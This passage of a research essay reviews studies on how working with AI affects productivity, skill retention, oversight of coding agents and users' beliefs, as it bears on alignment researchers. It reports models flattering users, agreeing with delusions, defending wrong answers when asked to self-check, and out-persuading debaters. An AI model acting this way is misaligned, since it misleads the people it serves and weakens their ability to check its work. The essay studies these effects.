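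The centaurs most often chose the right brand. Cyborgs and centaurs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and the self-automators' were less persuasive, though they produced them quickly. The cyborgs' extra effort didn't always protect them. When they asked the AI to check its own work, it sometimes defended a wrong answer so confidently that they accepted it. They had paid for the checking and got nothing for it. (The groups also differed in what they learned.)

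The consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have done better because they were already better analysts. There were also only about 34 centaurs. A trial that assigned people to each style would be more convincing.

An earlier experiment with 758 of the firm's consultants did assign access to GPT-4 at random. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues) found that on tasks the AI could handle well, people who used it finished 25 per cent faster and did better work. On a task chosen to be beyond the AI, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. An hour saved on each such task would be a net saving only if each extra mistake took less than about five hours to find and fix.

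### How far this carries over to alignment research

None of these studies tested a base model in Loom, and none tested alignment research. Some alignment research is programming, and the software results should apply fairly directly to that part. A researcher writing a small new experiment is like the developers with recent projects, who gained most. Someone who has spent five years on one theoretical problem is more like the developers in METR's first trial, because she can do much of the work from memory and the model lacks most of what she knows.

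Programmers can also run their code. Tests expose many mistakes within minutes, and customer complaints may expose others within weeks. An argument about whether a future model would deceive its developers can't be tested this way. A researcher can check it slowly, in which case $c$ may be much larger than it is for code. Or she can check it lightly and record a time saving, but any mistake she misses will take someone time to fix later, if anyone notices it.

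The consultants' results are a reason to be wary of the second option, because cyborgs wrote memos that were as persuasive as the centaurs' but less often right. The researchers could see this because they had designed the exercise to have a correct answer, but someone reading only the memos would have had trouble telling the difference. Much alignment research also reaches its readers as written arguments.

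Human review of code is already declining in AI development, the field that alignment researchers study. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight points lower for those that did, although this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. For "fleet operators", who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. Their review rate was therefore unusually low even before they used these agents.

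### What a direct trial would measure

A trial that compares the accuracy of people, AI agents and human-AI pairs could also measure time. It would need separate groups for Loom and for tuned assistants, and it would have to count everyone's hours, including reviewers'. Because the fastest method might simply be the one that skips most of the checking, an independent team would try to refute each result six months later, and the trial would also count the hours needed to fix whatever they found.

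The trial should record the time a researcher spends on the task separately from elapsed time, since she can do other work while an agent runs. Recordings like METR's could divide her time into prompting, reading, checking and repairing, and show which of these a better tool should reduce. Participants should also estimate how much time they saved, to find out whether researchers misjudge this as badly as the developers did.

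Organisers would have to stop people from withholding the tasks they most wanted AI for. METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive trials, and tasks it sets itself. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would make them less likely to withhold particular tasks. But more of the keenest AI users might then refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

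Cost is another obstacle. METR's first trial covered about 490 hours of work, or roughly \$74,000 at \$150 an hour, and its estimate still ranged from 2 to 39 per cent. The same number of month-long research tasks, at 160 hours each, would cost about \$5.9 million. A trial using afternoon-long tasks would be far cheaper, but it wouldn't measure the time a researcher loses by spending a month on a model's bad idea.

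## Do the people involved keep their skills and understanding?

Cyborgists expect people who think alongside a model to stay useful and well informed, while people who hand their work to agents gradually lose touch with it. This expectation involves three different abilities: designing a test for deception without any AI; explaining a test designed with a model, including why each step is there; and predicting what the model will do, for example that it will recommend its maker's own training method.

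Doing a task, understanding the result and predicting what the model will do are separate abilities. An editor may understand a novel but be unable to write one, and a programmer who has spent a year with an agent may know which jobs it will do badly but have forgotten how to do them herself. janus's claim that cyborgs make the best overseers is about predicting the model, so it could be true even if cyborgs could no longer do the work or understand it.

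### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less from a task when an AI helps them. The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and could read instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

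The people with AI averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone with AI completed both programs, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked what was wrong with a piece of code and why. People working without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one for those using AI. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, and people had to learn this to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably why the group without AI learned more. Debugging is also the skill people most need for checking AI-written code.

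The quiz came minutes after a short session, so it can't show what anyone would remember a year later. The participants also had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job.

### Engaged use compared with handing over

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
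|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

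Weighted by group size, the twelve people who used the AI to understand Trio averaged about 69 per cent on the quiz, slightly more than people without AI. The twelve who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged about 33 per cent, so almost all the loss of learning came from half of the AI users. Those who relied on the AI were also no faster, averaging about 24 minutes compared with 23 for those who used it to understand Trio, because the four who had it repeatedly fix their errors were so slow.

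This is the best evidence so far that engaged use preserves learning, because everyone in the table had the same AI. But the participants chose how to use it, so *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a map of such studies, classes these ways of using AI as observed, not randomised. Someone who already understood similar libraries could ask a few questions about concepts and write the code, while someone who was lost might keep asking the AI to fix the same bug. Prior knowledge would then explain both the behaviour and the score. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 per cent comes from two people.

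The result also supports a different kind of engagement from the one in the 2023 post. The people who learned most asked an assistant questions. That treats the AI as something like an oracle, which Kees and janus don't count as cyborgism, and a base model in Loom is much less useful for answering questions. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

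### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less from the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*, in which 54 computer science students each built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the examples. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

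The students then answered up to twelve questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what would happen if a particular line changed. They could see only the snippets that some of the questions included. The students who used the agent had produced more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions. They knew that they understood less and still preferred the agent, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all."

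All the students then had to add features to their games, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot's help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from better code. But when Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent tended to do worse. Good work can therefore hide a lack of understanding for a while. Beginners who used the agent handed in games as accurate as those of more skilled students, but understood them less well.

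Careful reviewing seemed to help. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78 per cent on the questions, compared with 62 per cent for six who let changes through without looking at them. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, but they still scored below the average for students who had written their own code.

This is a problem for cyborgism, because Loom users mostly read, cut and select text the model has written. They also compare several versions and reject most of them, which may teach them more than approving a single change, but the students did not have several versions to choose from.

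### Losing a skill that someone already has

The two programming experiments measured how much people learned from one task. To find out whether experts lose skills, researchers need records of the experts' work from before and after they started using AI. Hospitals keep such records for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor looks.

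Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, they compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

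If the doctors really lost skill, staying involved didn't prevent it. A doctor using this kind of AI still guides the camera, watches the whole examination and decides what to remove, which is close collaboration rather than delegation.

The study was observational, however, and the review points out that a general trend, the season or a change in the patients might explain the fall. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40 per cent of high-risk patients and 20 per cent of the rest. If they began to use AI mainly for high-risk patients, and the share of such patients among examinations without AI fell from 42 to 12 per cent, the detection rate would drop from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent without any loss of skill. That would be a very large change in the mix of patients, and Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for other factors, although they could adjust only for what the centres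 had recorded.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
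|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. They seem to have kept some of the improvement afterward, but their patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change between the first phase and the last. The experienced doctors showed no clear change at any point.

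The Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio of finding a polyp after using AI, compared with before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI also made no clear difference to these doctors while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

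The effect may also depend on when in a career someone starts using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concluded that doctors who had AI during their first training later performed better colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, too few to rule out that those trained with AI were simply more able.

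### How closely people watch agents

Someone who never looks at an agent's work can't understand it, however skilled they are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval.

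The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had run about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9 per cent of the time compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

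On this explanation, experienced users supervise differently, but not necessarily less. Suppose an agent attempts 100 actions, five of them harmful. An experienced user with automatic approval interrupts three of the harmful actions and misses two. A new user who reads every request refuses all five, so she is safer than the experienced user. If the new user instead approves every request without reading it, all five go through and she is less safe. She never interrupts in either case, so comparing the two users' safety requires counting the harmful actions each stopped.

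Individual people may also have changed less than the change in the figures. Users who didn't trust the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving mostly those who had always been happy to let it run.

To interrupt an agent at the right moment, a programmer has to notice that something is wrong. This takes the kind of debugging skill that people using AI learned less of in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A programmer who has always worked with agents may therefore supervise them less well than one who learned to program first.

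### Do heavy users predict models better?

janus's early observations about GPT-3 suggest that long use can teach someone how a model behaves. But there seems to be no published test of whether heavy users in general predict models better than other people do.

The nearest evidence is *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Heavy users read many such explanations, so they may come to think they know a model much better than they do.

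A test of how well heavy users can predict a model's answers should use questions that the model often gets wrong, or that have several reasonable answers. If a model answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly, someone who knows the subject can predict 90 per cent of its answers without knowing anything about the model. Experimenters could also repeat the test on the day a new model comes out, because janus expects the skill to carry over from one model to the next.

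### Habits that might preserve skill

Shi and colleagues suggested that people attempt a problem before asking the AI, so that they still make the corrections they would stop making after seeing its answer. This habit should also help them learn, because they face the difficulties themselves. The seven programmers who asked only about concepts did something similar. They ran into many errors and fixed them without help, yet they took no longer than most of the others.

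Asking for explanations is less reliable than Shen and Tamkin's results suggest. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64 per cent on the questions about their code. Students who pasted in the task instructions averaged 65 per cent, and those who told the agent in technical terms what to write averaged 74 per cent. Perhaps the six asked because they were already confused. But people can also easily read an explanation and feel that they have understood it when they have not. A researcher could check her understanding by explaining the work to a colleague and asking them to look for mistakes.

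Developers can build some of these habits into their tools. ChatGPT and Claude Code have modes that help the user learn. Balepur and colleagues suggest that when a user pastes in a task, an agent could ask them to look at the code and describe the change in technical terms. They also think developers should train agents to write more readable code, since the agent's users understood their programs better when the code was shorter and had fewer comments. But most of their students valued the agent for its speed and accuracy, and many users would probably turn off anything that slowed them down.

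Another habit is to work regularly without AI. This gives people practice, and it also shows whether they have lost any skill, as the last phase of the Norwegian trial did for the doctors. The cost depends on how much the AI helps. If it makes someone $S$ times as fast and she works without it for a share $r$ of her time, her output compared with never using AI is

$$r + (1-r)S.$$

A cyborg who works 1.33 times as fast with the AI loses about 5 per cent of her output if she works without it one day in five. Someone who delegates to the AI and works 4.1 times as fast loses about 15 per cent. As the AI improves, people lose a larger share of their output by staying in practice, so those who compete on speed will be tempted to stop practising.

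Even people who have agreed to work without AI don't always do so. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the second, which had more explicit instructions, about 25 per cent did. For the main study, the researchers used a different recruitment platform and checked recordings of the participants' screens.

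## Does the AI change what its user believes and wants?

An AI can shift people's opinions within minutes, even if it only offers to finish their sentences. Researchers have measured such shifts in many experiments, mostly in single sessions with members of the public. They have done far less research on changes in what people want.

### Suggestions that become the writer's own words

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good and to another that it is bad.

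People whose AI assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people whose assistant was critical of it were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The task took six minutes on average, and it also shifted people's opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group.

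Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and only 11.5 per cent came entirely from the assistant. People in a hurry leaned further towards its view, but those who spent four to six minutes writing did too, to a lesser degree. The effect was there from the start, whereas gradual persuasion by the assistant's arguments should have made later sentences lean more than the first ones. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without firm views may partly work out what they think from what they have just written.

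Few participants noticed the bias. Ten per cent of those whose view the assistant supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose view it opposed. So a researcher is probably least likely to notice a model's bias when she shares it.

Jakesch and colleagues made their assistant strongly one-sided and picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026 and summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, their topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on which many people already have firm opinions.

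Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that users' attitudes shifted towards the AI's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of the suggested words. This matters for cyborgism because a Loom user rejects most of what she reads, and may rely on that to protect her opinions from the model's influence. Attitudes shifted less among people who read the AI's arguments as a fixed list, so writing with the model seems to have an effect beyond that of reading its arguments.

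Telling participants about the bias, whether beforehand or afterwards, didn't help, according to a column in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which a warning did help. Participants judged whether tissue samples were diseased by looking at the proportion of dark or light cells, first with an AI's advice on 60 samples and then without it on 25. Those who had read a warning that the AI could be wrong picked up less of its bias. This may be because they could check the advice by looking at the cells again, whereas people can't check an opinion about how felons should be treated in the same way. Alignment research includes both kinds of question.

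*Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of an opinionated writing assistant, offers an explanation for the shift. Writers stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead used their judgement to evaluate and build on the assistant's suggestions. People who use Loom deliberately work this way.

A model that hasn't been instructed to argue for one side may instead mostly strengthen the opinions a researcher began with when it continues her notes. Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to follow participants who argued firmly against the view it was instructed to support, so they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before each participant's latest sentence to keep it arguing for that view.

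### Small biases that grow

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small error from people to an AI and back to people. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

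Fifty other people then judged 300 sets. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers were "sad" 56.3 per cent of the time, rising to 61.4 per cent in the last 50 sets. They gave those first answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

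People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no clear change. Those answers were less biased than the network's, and people also gave them less weight. Participants changed their minds in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network but only 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as a person's, participants still picked up the bias, but more slowly.

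The network enlarged the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Suppose the answers are random except that 53 per cent of them are "sad". A network that also answers "sad" 53 per cent of the time will match them on

$$0.53^2 + 0.47^2 \approx 50.2 \text{ per cent}$$

of the sets, while one that always answers "sad" will match 53 per cent. Training for accuracy therefore favours the extreme answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with this small bias, it did answer "sad" every time. When they trained one on correct answers with the same small bias added, the bias didn't grow.

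This gives janus a further reason to prefer base models. A base model learns to match how often each continuation occurs in its training text, so with ordinary sampling it should reproduce a 53 per cent lean at roughly 53 per cent. A tuned model that always gives its most likely answer is more like the network in the face experiments. But those experiments didn't involve language models, and a base model's training text can contain biases large enough to matter without being amplified.

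The same kind of learning can improve a person's judgement. In another task, people estimated what share of a field of dots was moving right. One algorithm's estimates were about 25 points too high, and after 30 rounds with it, people's own estimates had risen by about two points. Thirty rounds with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Relative to where people started, the two algorithms influenced them equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long either effect lasted.

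### Agreement that rewards a mistaken idea

A model that agrees with nearly everything can make a researcher more confident while giving her little evidence. Suppose she thinks an idea is equally likely to be right or wrong. She shows a model three versions of the argument for it, and the model approves of each. If she treats the model like a colleague who approves of 80 per cent of right ideas and 20 per cent of wrong ones, each approval multiplies her odds that the idea is right by four. After three, she is over 98 per cent sure. But if the model approves of 95 per cent of right ideas and 90 per cent of wrong ones, she should be only 54 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, but Demski and ukc10014 both complained that their models supported whatever they suggested.

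An AI that agrees with its users also affects how they treat other people. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering responses are common across the leading public models. These responses can make people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. They also make people trust, prefer and depend on the model more, so the people they harm have little reason to look for a different one.

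Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could leave the user with less control over their own beliefs and choices. In some, Claude emphatically agreed that the user was being persecuted or had a grand destiny. In others, it passed final moral judgement on people the user knew, or wrote entire personal messages that the user appeared to send unchanged.

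The severe forms appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were substantially more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. This is a share of conversations, which says little about the share of people affected. Fewer than one in a thousand means at most 1,500 of the conversations in the sample. They could have come from 1,500 people with one each, or from 15 people with a hundred each. If the risk were exactly one in a thousand every time, and the same for everyone, somebody who had 500 conversations in a year would have a

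$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39 \text{ per cent}$$

chance of at least one. In reality the risk probably varies greatly between people. Sharma and colleagues also measured the potential for harm in the text, not what happened to users afterwards.

Conversations with potential for harm became more common over time, and users rated conversations higher when that potential was greater. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

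In the worst cases, people come to believe something plainly false while a model keeps encouraging them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) study records of such cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Chat logs preserve the order of events, so a reader can check whether the user or the model first brought up an idea, and what the model wrote when the user had doubts. People's memories of such a period are probably less reliable. But logs from people who became deluded can't show how common delusions are among all users, or whether the same people would have become deluded without a model.

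### Deliberate persuasion

Writing assistants and agreeable chatbots can change someone's mind without anyone intending it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models that were instructed to persuade with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. The people they tried to persuade rated their agreement with a position on British policy, such as a proposed law, before and after a conversation of about 14 minutes.

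The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They still did 4.1 points worse than the AI.

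The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

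A Loom user also reads many claims, perhaps five pages for every page she keeps. The effect on her could be much weaker, because nobody has told the model to persuade her and its continuations may contradict one another. Still, the result is a reason to generate less text and read it more slowly. Doing so wouldn't be enough to make her safe, because even the slowed-down AI was about as persuasive as a coached debater.

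Persuasion also affected how much money people gave away. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the policy experiments a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

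Somebody who uses a model every day doesn't give the effect ten months to fade. If a shift of 12.9 points decays to 1.9 in 300 days at a steady rate, it loses about 0.64 per cent of what remains each day. Suppose daily use adds a much smaller shift of $s$ points in the same direction. The total will level off where the daily loss equals the daily gain:

$$\frac{s}{0.0064}, \quad \text{which is about 16 points when } s = 0.1.$$

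This figure is probably too high, since changes in opinion may fade quickly at first and a repeated argument may become less persuasive. But a shift of a tenth of a point a day, too small for any of these experiments to detect, could eventually exceed the effect of a single conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade.

Distrusting a model gives people some protection from its influence when they know it is arguing with them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a survey experiment on Americans with mistaken beliefs about economics, found that a model was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. The warnings given to people using a writing assistant didn't reduce its influence, perhaps because people don't see a suggested ending to their own sentence as an argument.

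### Long sessions and janus's remedy

The accounts of immersion come from people who spent far longer with a model than the participants in these experiments. In the comments on *Cyborgism*, the user who had felt no barrier between their thoughts and the text compared it to playing a video game and no longer noticing the controller. Being so absorbed made them vulnerable, because generated characters could say anything and their words hurt. The model also tended to continue negative thoughts, which could turn into a long branch of despairing text unless the user steered it towards something hopeful. The user described losing sleep while feeling "the weight of the world" on their shoulders, and eventually gave the practice up.

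janus had experienced the same loss of the boundary and had deliberately designed interfaces to produce it, because a good interface "should be 'invisible'". During their first months with GPT-3, the questions in the generated stories filled janus's mind even when they were away from the computer. At various points they were almost convinced that AI Dungeon had switched to a more powerful model or was learning from them. Neither was true. janus realised this, but the episode complicates their claim that close use teaches people how models behave, because for a while it had nearly taught janus something false.

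janus's remedy is to look at several continuations at once, so that each one seems arbitrary. janus also thinks that this makes a user less likely to grow attached to the model than someone who talks to one stable character in a chat window.

The evidence for this is janus's experience, and none of the experiments above compared people given one continuation with people given several. The nearest results are mixed. In Williams-Ceci's experiments, people who saw arguments in a list changed their views less than people who wrote with the assistant, but the list group wasn't writing with a model. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who saw three possible answers still missed more of Sonnet's mistakes than unaided raters did.

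Several continuations can reveal that a detail is arbitrary only if they differ on it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 86 per cent of the full sentences suggested by the assistant supported its assigned side. If a user saw five such sentences, and each had an independent 86 per cent chance of supporting that side, all five would do so with probability

$$0.86^5 \approx 0.47.$$

The biased opinion would therefore look like a consensus on the screen nearly half the time. The remedy may well work against a cruel remark that appears in one continuation out of five, but it won't reliably expose a bias that most continuations share. Such a bias may also feel true to the user, and text that felt true still affected janus.

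An experimenter could test this fairly simply by giving everyone the same biased model, showing some people one continuation at a time and others five, and comparing their opinions and moods before and after. Both groups should read the same amount of text. Otherwise, the people shown five continuations would see more of the model's claims, which could make the model more persuasive.

janus thought that most people who become cyborgs to work on alignment would not lose themselves in it, partly because the experience is disturbing as well as fun and constantly reminds them why the problem matters. But the commenter who lost sleep had felt the weight of the world on their shoulders, so a sense of mission may also be a reason to keep going for too long.

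### When the user's job is to judge AI

A safety researcher may be more or less open to influence than the people in these experiments. She knows that models can be biased and has probably thought about her subject for years. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The column in The Transmitter argues that expertise doesn't protect scientists from AI influence. Neither source tested alignment researchers, and knowing about policy is different from knowing how language models work.

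A researcher also spends much longer with a model than six or 14 minutes. This gives her time to find the flaws in an idea, discuss it with colleagues and test it. But it also gives a slight bias in the model more chances to influence her, and she may start to treat the model's opinions as background knowledge about her field.

The feedback loop could be a particular problem in her work. Suppose she labels thousands of transcripts as honest or deceptive, and after labeling each one sees the verdict of an AI grader that is slightly too lenient. If she learns as the people judging faces did, her own labels will become more lenient, even though she decides first. Her team may then use those labels to train the next grader, which could make it even more lenient. She would no longer be an independent check on the grader, so their agreement would misleadingly look like evidence that both were right.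 Writing down her answer first, as Shi and colleagues suggest, keeps the grader's verdict on that transcript from influencing her answer, but earlier verdicts could still influence it. She would also need to label some transcripts without ever seeing a verdict, and some whose correct labels her team already knows.

Evidence about aims is much thinner. People can give pennies to a well-known charity without changing what they care about, and the effect on donations had disappeared within months. Cheng and colleagues measured what people were willing to do about a conflict, which is closer to an aim but still concerns one situation. janus describes a real change of aim. When they found out about GPT-3 in 2020, solving alignment became their top priority. But they changed direction because of what the model's existence meant for the future, which people usually regard as a good reason.

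An experiment could detect an AI's influence on researchers' aims, even though an individual researcher may be unable to tell why her own have changed. The experimenter could randomly assign researchers one of two equally capable models that lean towards different research topics, then ask six months later which project each researcher wants to do next. If the choices followed the models' leanings, the models must have influenced them, even if the researchers gave good reasons for their choices. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share choosing a topic, the experimenter would need nearly 400 researchers in each group, all of whom would have to consent to an attempt to change their careers.
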